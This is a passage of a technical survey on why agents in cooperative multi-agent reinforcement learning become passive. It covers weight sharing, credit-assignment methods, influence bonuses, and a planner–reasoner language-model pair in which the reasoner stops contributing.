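The effect of sharing weights also depends on the learning method. HAPPO updates the agents' policies one after another, but if the agents share weights, each update changes every agent's policy. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) reports that HAPPO became unstable with shared weights and that some of its runs on MMM2 never converged. An engineer who switches to shared weights should therefore check that the method still trains reliably before concluding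 that an agent is lazy.

### Sharing among similar agents

A designer can compromise between full sharing and full separation by giving each group of similar agents its own network. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, find the groups automatically. Before training, they let all the agents act at random and record what happens. One network turns each agent's number into a short code, and another uses the code, with the agent's observation and action, to predict its next observation and reward. Agents with similar codes respond to the world in similar ways, so they share a policy network.

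Christianos and colleagues compared this with the simpler choices on 12 tasks. The table gives the average of each run's best score on three of them. In the first, 30 agents have to reach landmarks of their own colour but can't see which colour that is. In the second, 16 warehouse robots of two kinds each earn 1 point for delivering a shelf of the right colour. The third is MMM2, where the team has seven marines, two marauders and a medical aircraft.

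| Task | Separate | Shared | Shared with identifiers | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured landmarks, five colours | −401 | −1,438 | −547 | −372 |
| Coloured warehouse, 16 robots | 0.33 | 1.03 | 21.30 | 32.27 |
| MMM2 | 72 | 129 | 168 | 179 |

Separate networks did well on the landmarks, where every agent gets frequent feedback about its distance from the goal. They failed in the warehouse, where deliveries are rare and a robot with its own network can't learn from the others' successes. Full sharing without identifiers failed at both because the network had no way to determine which colour an agent should look for. Making the network larger didn't solve the problem with identifiers. In a separate landmark test, a network that grew with the number of colours still did poorly.

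Only MMM2 has a team reward, so it's the most relevant of the three to lazy agents. Even plain sharing beat separate networks there. Christianos and colleagues suggest that the units need to act alike, for instance by attacking the same target, and that sharing may help agents learn from a common reward. The second idea fits the calculation above, in which a shared network pools trials to overcome noise. However, the paper doesn't report each unit's contribution, so we can't tell whether lazy agents contributed to the low score for separate networks. The gap between selective sharing and sharing with identifiers on MMM2 is small compared with the variation between runs.

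Selective sharing can't solve the two-task problem because it puts two agents with the same abilities and rewards in the same group, even if the team needs them to do different things. The paper acknowledges this limitation. Selective sharing should work better in Checkers, where the players' unequal rewards let the prediction network distinguish them.

Grouping agents before training also misses differences that appear only later. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes measuring the differences repeatedly during training and regrouping the agents each time. If the number of groups is uncertain, too many is safer than too few. In a warehouse test with nine robots and three colours, Christianos and colleagues found that extra groups made little difference but too few lowered the score.

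### Rewarding agents for being different

A designer can also keep a shared network and add a reward for behaving differently. In *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021), agents earn a bonus when their actions and observations reveal which agent produced them. Each agent's value estimate is the sum of a shared part and a private part, and a penalty keeps the private part close to zero unless it's useful.

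Li and colleagues illustrate the method with four agents that start in a central room and collect dots from four outer rooms. The paths to the rooms are 4, 8, 8 and 12 squares long, but each agent sees only a 5-by-5 area. With the diversity bonus, the agents spread out to different rooms. The parts of the network private to each agent had the most effect in the central room and on the paths, where the agents needed to separate. The shared part had the most effect inside the outer rooms, where they all needed the same skill.

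The method also beat the alternatives in simulated football and on the hardest StarCraft maps. Removing the penalty on the private parts of the network lowered performance in both games, so more diversity isn't always better. The bonus wasn't enough without private parts, since a version with a fully shared network and agent identifiers did worse in football than QPLEX, an existing method with no bonus.

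A diversity bonus doesn't directly prevent laziness. In a team of two, an agent that always stands still is easy to tell from one that works, so the pair can earn as much of the bonus as two agents doing different useful jobs. Only the team reward favours the two working agents. With three agents, the bonus discourages two from idling in the same way but still allows one to idle. The diversity score that Tessera and colleagues use has the same weakness, because it measures how differently agents would act on the same observations. An auditor shouldn't treat a high score as evidence that every agent contributes.

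### Exploration under a shared policy

More exploration can help a passive agent discover something useful, but when agents share a network, each agent's random actions affect the weights they all use. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with 900 agents on a grid, all using one network. At every step, each agent chose to cooperate with its four neighbours or defect. Two cooperators each get 1 point and two defectors get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets $1+D$ and the cooperator loses $D$, so a larger $D$ strengthens the incentive to defect.

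Cooperation fell as exploration or $D$ increased. The researchers measured cooperation after training, with learning switched off and the same low randomness in every case, so the drop wasn't just the direct effect of random actions. As exploration increased, the network's estimated values for cooperating and defecting moved closer together. Giving the network both the current exploration level and how far training had progressed kept cooperation steady.

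These agents face a social dilemma. Each receives its own average payoff rather than a pure team reward, and defecting earns it $D$ more in the current round whatever a neighbour does. A defector therefore differs from a lazy agent, which has failed to learn what would benefit it. If the whole team received each pair's combined payoff, $D$ would cancel out, leaving 2 points with two cooperators, 1 with one and 0 with none. Cooperating would then always be better for the team, whatever the value of $D$.

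The study also doesn't show that less sharing would produce more cooperation. When Weng and Lee split the agents into ten random groups, each with its own network, cooperation became less sensitive to high exploration but was much lower to begin with. They had to define a collapse as cooperation below 15% for the groups, compared with 55% for the single network. For a team with a shared reward, the study is a reason to test several levels of exploration rather than assume that more is better.

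### Fitting the network to the task

Sharing is a good starting point when agents have the same abilities, the same action has the same effect on the team reward whoever takes it, and each agent can tell from its observations what to do. There is more reason to share when rewards are rare or the team is large, because pooled experience matters most in those cases. If agents with the same observations must do different things, the designer should give them identifiers or let them use memory to settle their roles. Agents with different bodies, or whose actions have very different effects on the reward, should have separate networks or one network per group. Fully separate networks make most sense in a small team where each agent gets frequent feedback.

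Each agent's removal score can show whether the choice of how much to share was wrong. In the two-task example, a team that divides the work earns 2 points, and each agent has a removal score of 1. If both agents choose at random because the network can't distinguish them, the team averages 1.5 points and each agent scores 0.5. Low, equal scores suggest that the agents need identifiers or more separate weights if the agents also often choose the same task. If one agent does a task and the other idles, the team earns 1 point and the scores are 1 and 0. When the same role scores near zero from different starting positions, the identifier or the agent's separate network may be at fault.

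An engineer can run the replacement test quickly by giving the idle agent the active agent's identifier or, if the networks are separate, a copy of the active agent's weights. If the team's result rises, the engineer can try sharing more of the network or training without identifiers. If it doesn't rise, the two agents may be competing for the same task, as in the two-task example, and retraining the idle agent beside its frozen teammate is the better test.

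## Choosing how credit is given to each agent

A training program also has to turn the team reward into a learning signal for each agent. The simplest method, flat credit, gives every agent the same signal. Other methods estimate how much each agent's own behaviour mattered. An example with two warehouse robots helps to compare these methods. One robot delivers a parcel for 5 points. The other idles, although it could add 2 points by working. A good method should lead the idle robot to work more often.

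### Value decomposition

Value decomposition estimates the team's future reward as a sum of one term per agent. For two agents with histories $h_1$ and $h_2$ and actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, Sunehag and colleagues write

$$Q(h_1,h_2,a_1,a_2)\approx Q_1(h_1,a_1)+Q_2(h_2,a_2)$$

Neither agent has a reward of its own. The network learns both terms from the team reward alone. Let $y$ be the target for the sum, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of what follows. Training lowers the squared error

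$$L=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(y-Q_1-Q_2)^2$$

The derivatives give the direction in which training moves each term:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial Q_1}=-\frac{\partial L}{\partial Q_2}=y-Q_1-Q_2$$

Both terms receive the same correction, whichever robot earned the reward. They can differ only because each depends on what its own robot has observed and done.

Suppose a parcel is waiting in half the episodes, the idle robot never works, and all estimates start at zero. If both robots can see the parcel, their terms always change together. Each ends up at 2.5 when there is a parcel and 0 when there isn't, so the idle robot is credited with half the value of deliveries it had no part in. If the idle robot can't see the parcel, its term can't vary with the reward and settles at 1.67. The busy robot's term is then 3.33 with a parcel and −1.67 without one. The idle robot gets credit in both cases, so an auditor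 shouldn't read these terms as contributions.

A high value does no harm by itself, because the robot compares its own estimates for working and idling. Value decomposition helps with that comparison. In the earlier example of spurious rewards, a teammate improved from 1 point per episode to 5, and an independent learner needed 11 tries at working to learn that it could add 2 points. With value decomposition, the two terms share the teammate's improvement, so the estimate for idling rises by 2 rather than 4. If both terms use the same step size and settle between tries, the agent needs 5 tries. At the earlier rate of exploration, that takes about 200 episodes instead of 440. If the engineer has already turned exploration off, the agent stays idle with either method.

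A sum also can't represent an action that is worthwhile only when a teammate takes it too. In the crate example, lifting was worth 8 points less than any other action while the partner acted at random. The best-fitting sum reproduces that gap, so both agents still learn to leave the crate alone.

QMIX, a later method, replaces the sum with a network that also receives the global state. It multiplies the correction to each agent's term by a weight that depends on the situation and is never negative. So when the team does better than expected, the idle robot's term may rise less than the busy robot's, but it won't fall.

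### Comparing an action with its alternatives

A more direct approach compares what happened with what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. The difference reward for agent $a$ is

$$D^a=r(s,\mathbf{u})-r\bigl(s,(\mathbf{u}^{-a},c^a)\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the state, $\mathbf{u}$ lists all agents' actions, and $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$ leaves out agent $a$'s action. The default action $c^a$ replaces the missing action. If the default is to do nothing, this is the single-step comparison that Mahjoub and colleagues average to measure agent importance, but here the agent learns from it. The idle robot earns 0 for idling and 2 for working, whatever its teammate does.

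Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, trace difference rewards to Wolpert and Tumer (2002). They point out that the second term doesn't depend on what agent $a$ did, so any change of action that raises $D^a$ also raises the team reward. The plain team reward is just as well aligned, as *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) acknowledges, so the advantage of difference rewards must be that they are easier to learn from. According to *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, the subtraction removes some of the noise from other agents' activity. In the earlier calculation, an agent in a team of $n$ needed $8n$ trials per action to detect its own effect, but it needs only 8 if the comparison keeps its teammates' actions and luck the same.

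The alignment holds only within a step. In Checkers, a player that clears a lemon loses the team 1 point now and saves it 10 points later, when the teammate walks through the gap. By then the lemon is gone in both of the cases being compared, so the player is credited only with the loss and learns to leave lemons alone. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* avoids this with a stricter definition, which removes everything the agent's action affects, including later events. However, the designer has to know what those effects are to calculate it.

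Like agent importance, difference rewards need an extra simulation per agent at every step and a sensible default action. Sunehag and colleagues considered them impractical because they require knowledge of the system's state.

Foerster and colleagues' method, COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), replaces the extra simulations with a learned estimate. During training, a network called the critic receives the state and the joint action and estimates the total future reward, $Q(s,\mathbf{u})$. Each agent then learns from

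$$A^a=Q(s,\mathbf{u})-\sum_{u'}\pi^a(u')\,Q\bigl(s,(\mathbf{u}^{-a},u')\bigr)$$

The sum is the average value of agent $a$'s possible actions, weighted by their probability under its policy $\pi^a$, with its teammates' actions held fixed. The designer doesn't need to choose a default action. Because $Q$ covers later rewards, COMA can also give credit for clearing lemons. The critic takes the teammates' actions as inputs and outputs a value for each action of one agent, so with five agents and eight actions each it needs 8 outputs rather than 32,768. After training, the agents act without the critic.

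Suppose the idle robot works in a random 5% of episodes, and the busy robot misses its delivery in 10% because it is exploring. The table shows the signals the idle robot would receive. The second row subtracts the team's average reward of 4.6, as many methods do to reduce noise. The COMA row assumes a perfect critic.

| Signal | Delivery made, robot idles | Delivery made, robot works | Delivery missed, robot idles | Delivery missed, robot works |
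|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Team reward minus its average | 0.4 | 2.4 | −4.6 | −2.6 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| COMA | −0.1 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 1.9 |

With the team reward minus its average, the robot gets a positive signal for idling whenever its teammate delivers and a negative one for working whenever its teammate fails. The counterfactual signals don't have this problem. In every row, though, working averages 2 points more than idling. With enough data, all four signals therefore push the robot's policy in the same direction. This follows from the way policy methods learn, because subtracting any amount $b$ that doesn't depend on the agent's own action leaves the average update unchanged:

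$$\sum_u \pi(u)\,\nabla\log\pi(u)\,b=b\,\nabla\sum_u\pi(u)=0$$

COMA compares an agent's action with its average action, an older idea that *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls aristocrat utility. This utility is hard to optimize with methods that learn values, because the policy and the utility depend on each other. COMA avoids the problem because its baseline has no effect on the average update. Foerster and colleagues show this from the fact that the action probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

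Counterfactual credit can thus help an agent that is passive because of noise, but it doesn't give a passive agent a reason to practise. If nothing the agent can do changes the reward yet, every action gets zero credit. When the default action is leaving the ball, the weaker footballer gets an average difference reward of −0.4 for shooting, so it learns to stop shooting sooner than it would from a noisy team reward.

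COMA's critic also has to learn from the same noisy team reward. If the idle robot almost never works, the critic has little data on what working would achieve. Foerster and colleagues found that COMA did significantly better on average than other actor-critic methods in StarCraft battles where each unit saw little of the map. But *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) cites a later benchmark in which QMIX and another method clearly outperformed COMA.

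### Rewarding influence

When rewards are rare, a passive agent may need a reason to act before its actions help the team. LAIES (Lazy Agents Avoidance through Influencing External States), a method by Liu and colleagues, gives the agent a bonus for affecting its surroundings.

Liu and colleagues divide the state into an internal part, which describes the agents, and an external part, which describes everything else. They ask what would happen to the external part if someone set one agent's action by hand and left the rest of the situation alone. An agent is fully lazy if its action has no causal effect on the next external state, and a team is fully lazy if its joint action has none.

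To estimate these effects, LAIES trains a model that predicts the next external state from the current state, the history and the joint action. The program can then swap one agent's action and compare predictions without rerunning the environment. It calculates the prediction for each of the agent's other available actions and averages them. Up to a constant factor, the agent's effect is

$$E_j=\Bigl\|\hat s(a_j)-\operatorname*{mean}_{a'\neq a_j}\hat s(a')\Bigr\|^2$$

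where $\hat s(a_j)$ is the predicted external state after agent $j$'s actual action, with its teammates' actions unchanged.

Liu and colleagues build two bonuses from such effects and combine them into one extra reward. The individual diligence bonus is based on the effect of one agent's action, and the collaborative diligence bonus on the effect of the joint action. The collaborative bonus matters for objects like the two-person crate, which moves only when both agents lift.

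Suppose an agent beside a light crate has five actions, and only one of them pushes the crate, by one square. Pushing has an effect of 1. Standing still has an effect of about 0.06, which is a quarter squared, because the other four actions move the crate a quarter of a square on average. By this definition, an agent too far away to push is fully lazy, but one that stands beside the crate without pushing is not. A bonus equal to the effect would still be 16 times larger for pushing than for standing still.

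Liu and colleagues report state-of-the-art results with LAIES on sparse-reward versions of the StarCraft battles and Google Research Football, a simulated football game. Researchers with a competing method later tested LAIES in *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (2024), where teams earned a reward only for eliminating every enemy. LAIES did best among the methods that didn't use a language model, but worse than the paper's own method, which uses a language model to pick out important states to explore. This result is useful support for LAIES because the researchers had no stake in its success. However, they note that LAIES relies on handcrafted knowledge about the state.

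That reliance matters because an agent can have influence without being useful. $E_j$ is a squared distance, so it has no sign, and moving a crate away from its target counts as much as moving it closer.

LAIES guards against busywork mainly by counting only changes to the external state, so an agent is not rewarded for running in circles. The designer can narrow the external state further, for instance to the enemies' health in a battle, where most ways of influencing it also help to win. In a kitchen or an office, many changes are pointless, so the designer would need to know in advance which ones matter. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the state can be split into internal and external parts.

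A bonus that is too large can also draw agents away from the task. Suppose winning is worth 1 point and ends the episode, while shoving a crate back and forth earns a bonus of 0.02 per step. Over 150 steps, the shoving earns 3 points, so an agent scores more this way than by winning early. To prevent this, an engineer can keep the total bonus available in an episode below the reward for winning, or gradually reduce the bonus to zero during training.

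A bonus for influence can also fail to make agents coordinate. Park, Lee and Han (2025), in *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with two agents and two heavy boxes. One agent can barely move a box alone. The team earns 100 points if both agents push the same box to a wall and loses 1 point if they run out of time. LAIES failed even though it rewarded influence on the relevant part of the environment, the positions of the boxes. Plain QMIX and two exploration methods also failed.

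Park and colleagues' method, FIM, keeps a running total of the team's influence on each part of the state. If $I_t$ is the influence on one part at step $t$, the total is $e_t=\gamma e_{t-1}+I_t$, and the agents earn

$$I_t\cdot\max(e_{t-1},1)$$

for that part. The total makes it worthwhile to stick with the same box. With $\gamma=0.9$ and an influence of 1 per step, five steps on one box earn about 10.0 points, while five steps that alternate between the boxes earn about 5.6. FIM also gives more weight to the parts of the state that show the least varied changes under the current policies, so the designer doesn't have to choose them. FIM solved the task, but it failed when the researchers removed either the running total or the weights.

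The weights replace the designer's judgement with the assumption that whatever is hard to change is worth changing. That holds for the boxes, but agents might put the same effort into moving a heavy cabinet in a corner, for no benefit. *Credit Assignment and Efficient Exploration based on Influence Scope* (2025) instead takes a particular state as the team's goal and assigns each agent the parts of that goal it can influence. The paper reports a 56% improvement over the strongest competing method on one StarCraft map with very rare rewards. With such a goal, an agent gains nothing by pushing a crate back and forth, but the method still depends on the team having a good goal.

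### Withholding reward from uninvolved agents

Independent Causal Learning, the method by Pina and colleagues, targets false praise instead. *Causality Detection for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* multiplies the team reward by a factor $c_i$ before agent $i$ learns from it:

$$Q_i^{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,Q_i^{\text{old}}+\alpha\,(c_i\,r+\gamma M_i)$$

The factor is 1 if the agent's observations caused the reward and 0 if they didn't. "Caused" here means Granger-caused, which is to say that the agent's past observations help to predict the reward. Everything else is the same as in ordinary independent learning.

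In practice, the researchers wrote a rule for each of their two tasks. In Predator-Prey, four agents hunt two moving prey, and any two agents can capture one. An agent receives the reward for a capture only if it could see a prey just before. In Lumberjacks, four agents fell trees, some of which need several agents at once. An agent receives the reward for a felled tree only if, just before, it could see enough agents, counting itself, to fell one of the trees in view.

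Under such a rule, the idle warehouse robot gets nothing when its teammate delivers a parcel it can't see. Its estimate of the reward for idling falls towards zero, so working, which adds 2 points, soon looks better. But if the robot can see the parcel, it still receives the full 5 points for doing nothing.

All the methods compared learned to solve Predator-Prey, although independent learners without the causal factor scored slightly lower. In 50 test episodes, the agents with the causal factor took a greater part in the captures. In Lumberjacks, independent learners fell short of the best reward. Independent Causal Learning reached it, but more slowly than QMIX.

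The rules have two weaknesses. An agent that watches two teammates catch a prey gets full credit, while an agent that drives the prey towards them and then loses sight of it gets none. The designer also needs to know the task well enough to write the rules. To remove that requirement, the researchers trained a model to detect the causal relations from recorded episodes. Its output matched the handwritten rules 68% of the time in Predator-Prey and 67% in Lumberjacks. When it was wrong, it mostly gave credit where the rules gave none, which is less harmful because the agent then learns from the team reward as usual. The researchers don't report training a team with the detector, so its expected benefit is untested.

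### Hidden gifts

Some helpful actions lead to a reward only after a teammate does something the helper never sees. Malenfant and Richards (2025) designed a task around such an action in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Two agents move around a small grid that has a locked door for each of them but only one key. An agent earns 0.5 points for opening its door, and both earn 1 more point if both doors open within 150 steps. To earn the shared point, the first agent to use the key must drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and an agent that picks up the key cannot see whether its teammate has already used it.

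Agents trained with any of nine methods, including value decomposition, QMIX, COMA, MAPPO and IPPO, opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Agents trained with value decomposition or QMIX stopped dropping the key. MAPPO agents learned to open their own doors but then kept the key. COMA agents occasionally dropped it but still failed, which the researchers attribute to a counterfactual baseline that made the training loss excessively negative.

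Agents lose their own reward if they drop the key before using it, so they need to know when to drop it. But the methods that the researchers retested still failed when agents received signals showing whether their door was open and whether they held the key. Adding a record of each agent's own last action helped, because its network could then remember that it had dropped the key when the shared reward arrived. With this record, agents that each learned separately using a plain policy-gradient method solved the task much more often than chance, although their success varied a lot. COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed even with the record.

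Malenfant and Richards then derived a correction to account for the shared reward depending on a teammate whose policy is also changing. One form of it uses only the agent's own policy. In the final version of their paper, published in 2026, they report that this form gave the steadiest results and did better than LOLA, an existing method that anticipates the teammate's learning but needs access to the teammate's policy. The correction requires a reward that can be separated into individual and shared parts, and a pure team reward can't be. Malenfant and Richards don't know why MAPPO and IPPO failed even with the action record, but suggest that the limit PPO places on each update may be involved.

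An agent that keeps the key is lazy only in the broad sense that a different policy of its own would add more to the result. It isn't idle, because it finds the key, opens its door and earns its individual reward. It isn't a free-rider either, because it would lose nothing by dropping the key after use. Its teammate looks idle but can't open its own door without the key, so retraining only the teammate would be pointless.

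The removal test would be misleading here. Suppose whichever agent finds the key opens its door and keeps the key, and a lone agent always finds it. The pair earns 0.5 points, as does each agent alone, so both removal scores are zero and each agent looks redundant, although the task needs both. An auditor can find the fault by programming the first agent to drop the key after using it. If the team's score rises, the first agent's policy was the cause. Causal filtering could make this fault worse, because a rule based on what an agent sees would withhold the shared reward from an agent that dropped the key and walked away.

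### The case for flat credit

On several well-known benchmarks, agents that learn from the team reward alone do as well as agents trained with credit-assignment methods. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), IPPO matched or beat the leading methods that estimate a joint value for the team. The researchers suggest that IPPO may cope better with teammates whose behaviour keeps changing.

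Yu and colleagues extended the comparison to four benchmarks. Their two methods, IPPO and MAPPO, both subtract a learned estimate of the expected reward, much like the second row of the warehouse table, but neither estimates what each agent contributed. IPPO's estimate uses only the agent's own observations, while MAPPO's also uses global information during training. Yu and colleagues tuned QMIX as thoroughly as their own methods. The table gives median win rates, in percent, on five of the harder StarCraft maps. The MAPPO column shows the better of its two versions.

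| Map | IPPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 87.5 | 89.1 | 75.8 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 69.5 | 93.8 | 39.1 |
| MMM2 | 86.7 | 90.6 | 87.5 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 84.4 | 88.3 | 9.4 |
| Corridor | 98.4 | 100.0 | 84.4 |

MAPPO's lead was larger in football. With three attackers against one defender, it scored in 88% of attempts and QMIX in 8%. In the card game Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, two-player teams averaged about 24 with IPPO, MAPPO or value decomposition. With five players, MAPPO averaged 23.0, value decomposition 21.3 and IPPO 20.8. So with flat credit, scores fell less in larger teams when the value network had global information.

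These results are strong evidence that a team can reach a high score without estimates of individual credit, but much weaker evidence that flat credit prevents laziness, because the comparisons report only team scores. MAPPO's median win rate was 100% on 14 of the 23 StarCraft maps, so an idle marine on one of those maps couldn't raise the win rate by joining in. Maps where the team is outnumbered are more informative. A team of five that beats six opponents almost nine times in ten probably doesn't have a marine that never fights, though in a team of 27, one idle marine would be hard to notice from the win rate.

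The set-up also made persistent idleness less likely. Agents with the same observations and actions shared their weights. In football, every agent saw the full state, and the shared reward was the sum of detailed individual rewards, so feedback was frequent. Flat credit may not work as well for agents that have separate weights, see only part of the state and are rarely rewarded.

Later tests with rare rewards support that caution, but they don't favour credit assignment over flat credit. *Imagine, Initialize, and Explore* reports that QMIX and MAPPO both failed in its StarCraft battles, and attributes this to their needing frequent rewards to calculate their learning targets. Both kinds of method also failed at the hidden-gifts task, though plain policy-gradient agents succeeded once they received their own last action as input. In Cardei and colleagues' warehouse, the MAPPO robots delivered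 less than the IPPO robots, so the global information that helped in Hanabi doesn't always help.

Flat credit with PPO and shared weights is therefore a reasonable starting point for a team of similar agents with frequent rewards, provided the engineer also measures each agent's contribution. If an agent's estimates suggest that noise is the problem, a counterfactual baseline is worth trying. If rewards are too rare, an influence bonus may get the agent to start acting. Neither is likely to help an agent whose practice lowers the team's reward. That agent needs to train alone or beside frozen teammates first.

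A benchmark that could reveal lazy agents would need a task that part of the team could not complete alone, separate weights for each agent in at least some runs, and removal scores for every agent. It should also cover language models, since *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* found lazy behaviour in a team of only two agents.

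## When one of two cooperating language models stops contributing

In *ReMA*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of language-model agents to solve mathematics problems. A planner breaks the problem into steps, checks progress and decides what to do next, while a reasoner carries out the steps and writes the final answer. In the single-turn version, the planner writes one plan and the reasoner writes one solution. In the multi-turn version, the planner reads each reply before writing its next instruction.

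The two versions also train differently. Single-turn pairs are separate copies of a model, and the program updates one while the other stays frozen. Multi-turn pairs share all their weights. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, identifies the role.

A multi-turn attempt earns 1 point if the reasoner's last message gives the right answer and the planner's last message declares the problem finished. The program makes 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the average of the 16 scores, divided by their standard deviation. Every turn in an attempt gets the same advantage, whichever agent wrote it. Under this flat credit, a reasoner that only repeats the planner's answer in the last turn gets as much credit as the planner.

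Wan and colleagues report that multi-turn training improved performance by about 5% on average across seven benchmarks. But the outcome depended heavily on their limits on message length and number of turns. With some limits, the model repeated itself at length within one message or gave empty replies after a few turns.

### A reasoner that writes nothing

Zhang, Li and colleagues studied such replies in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*. In one of their examples, a ReMA pair has to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner's first message already contains the whole calculation, $7!/2!=2{,}520$, which accounts for the two Ls but not the two Es. The reasoner sends a blank reply. The planner then declares the problem finished, and the reasoner gives 2,520 as the answer. In a pair trained with their repaired method, Dr. MAMR, the planner instructs the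 reasoner to count the letters. The reasoner finds both repeated letters and gets the right answer, $7!/(2!\,2!)=1{,}260$.

Other reasoners summarized or copied the planner's text, so counting blank replies would miss part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured influence by hiding text, a technique they adapted from Bogdan and colleagues (2025). They block the model's attention to one message, which stops the model from using it, and see how far the probabilities for the next message move. If $p(w)$ is the probability of the next word $w$ with everything visible and $q(w)$ is its probability with the message hidden, a standard measure of the change is

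$$\sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Suppose only two words are possible, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. If hiding the message changes these to 50% each, the result is 0.37. If it changes them to 88% and 12%, the result is 0.002, and the message hardly mattered.

Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training of a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew. Prompts that discouraged trivial replies narrowed the gap, but the reasoner still had less influence than before training. The table shows the accuracy Zhang and colleagues report for each version on MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

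| Version | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0 | 375 |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4 | 372 |
| Trained with ReMA, told to avoid trivial replies | 75.6 | 378 |
| Trained with Dr. MAMR | 78.6 | 393 |

A figure caption in the same paper gives 78.4 for the last version, one problem fewer. The fall from 75.0 to 74.4 is only three problems out of 500, and each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the accuracy scores are weak evidence that ReMA training did any harm.

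The first two scores may not belong to the agents whose influence was low. Wan and colleagues report the same 75.0 and 74.4 for the same model, but their 75.0 is for one untrained model working alone, and their 74.4 is for a single-turn pair with separate weights. The two papers' untrained scores match on all seven benchmarks and their ReMA scores match on four, although the papers describe different training problems. If the scores come from Wan and colleagues' earlier paper, the 74.4 describes a pair that had no intermediate turns, so neither agent could have left one blank.

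The influence measurements are better evidence of a passive reasoner, but they have two limits. A reasoner that checks and confirms a correct plan may barely change what the planner writes next, yet the same reasoner could catch an error in another plan. The measure also leaves out the reasoner's last message, which contains the answer, because no message follows it. A removal test would cover both cases. An engineer could replace the reasoner's intermediate replies with blanks and count how many problems the pair still solves. To test the last message, the engineer could have the planner write the final answer itself.

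### Dividing the signal by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues trace the fault to the way ReMA's training formula averages the learning signal over an attempt's turns, which is meant to keep long conversations from dominating training. Each turn in an attempt with advantage $A$ and $T$ turns gets a weight of $A/T$. The table compares a two-turn conversation with a four-turn one.

| Final answer | Advantage | Weight per turn, 2 turns | Weight per turn, 4 turns |
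|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | +1/2 | +1/4 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1/2 | −1/4 |

Suppose two attempts are identical up to the reasoner's first reply. In one, the reasoner leaves a blank and the planner soon ends the conversation. In the other, the reasoner works through the problem and the conversation lasts twice as long. If both reach the right answer, training reinforces the blank twice as strongly as the useful reply, because it divides each attempt's signal by the attempt's length. More generally, the paper's theorem shows that the shorter attempt has the larger effect on that turn unless the longer attempt's signal, before division, is larger by a factor of at least the ratio of their lengths.

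The theorem compares only the sizes of the two effects. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* adds that when both attempts have negative advantages, the shorter one "is penalized less", but the bottom row of the table shows that it is penalized more. A larger effect with a minus sign pushes the reasoner more strongly away from the short attempt, so wrong answers make it less likely to leave a blank again.

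Right and wrong answers can therefore cancel out. Suppose a group has eight attempts, four with two turns and four with four turns, and half of each kind are right. The two-turn attempts get $2\times\tfrac12-2\times\tfrac12=0$ in total, and the four-turn attempts also get zero. In this group, dividing by the number of turns doesn't favour either kind.

The same holds more generally when the reasoner has two options. Let a share $s$ of attempts take the short option, with accuracy $q_S$ and $T_S$ turns, and let the rest take the long option, with accuracy $q_L$ and $T_L$ turns. In a large group, the average advantage of the short option is proportional to $(1-s)(q_S-q_L)$ and that of the long option to $-s(q_S-q_L)$. Apart from a positive factor, the net push towards the short option is

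$$(q_S-q_L)\left(\frac{1-s}{T_S}+\frac{s}{T_L}\right)$$

The second bracket is always positive, so training moves towards whichever option is more accurate, and the number of turns affects only the speed. This analysis leaves out the method's limits on the size of each update.

Dividing by turns can create a bias when the reasoner has more than two options. Suppose that out of eight attempts, two with blanks and two with careful replies are right, and four with miscalculations are wrong. Each blank then gets +1/2 and each careful reply +1/4, so blanks become more likely relative to careful replies. If the blanks and careful replies were the wrong attempts instead, blanks would become less likely relative to careful replies. Dividing by turns therefore favours blanks over equally accurate careful replies only on problems where both do better than average, for instance because the planner can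 solve the problem alone.

Zhang and colleagues support their explanation with conversations from the first 20 training steps. Those with blank or copied replies consistently had fewer turns than the others. But easy problems also need fewer turns and leave the reasoner less to do, so a fair test would compare attempts at the same problem. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 conference version of *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* still presents the analysis as showing why laziness arises. The arithmetic supports the narrower claim that the division can add to laziness on some problems.

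### How the repair works

Dr. MAMR makes three changes to ReMA. The first is to remove the division by the number of turns, so that a turn has the same weight in a short conversation as in a long one.

The next change rewards influential messages. For each message, the program calculates

$$\Delta=\ln P(\text{next message}\mid\text{message hidden})-\ln P(\text{next message}\mid\text{message visible})$$

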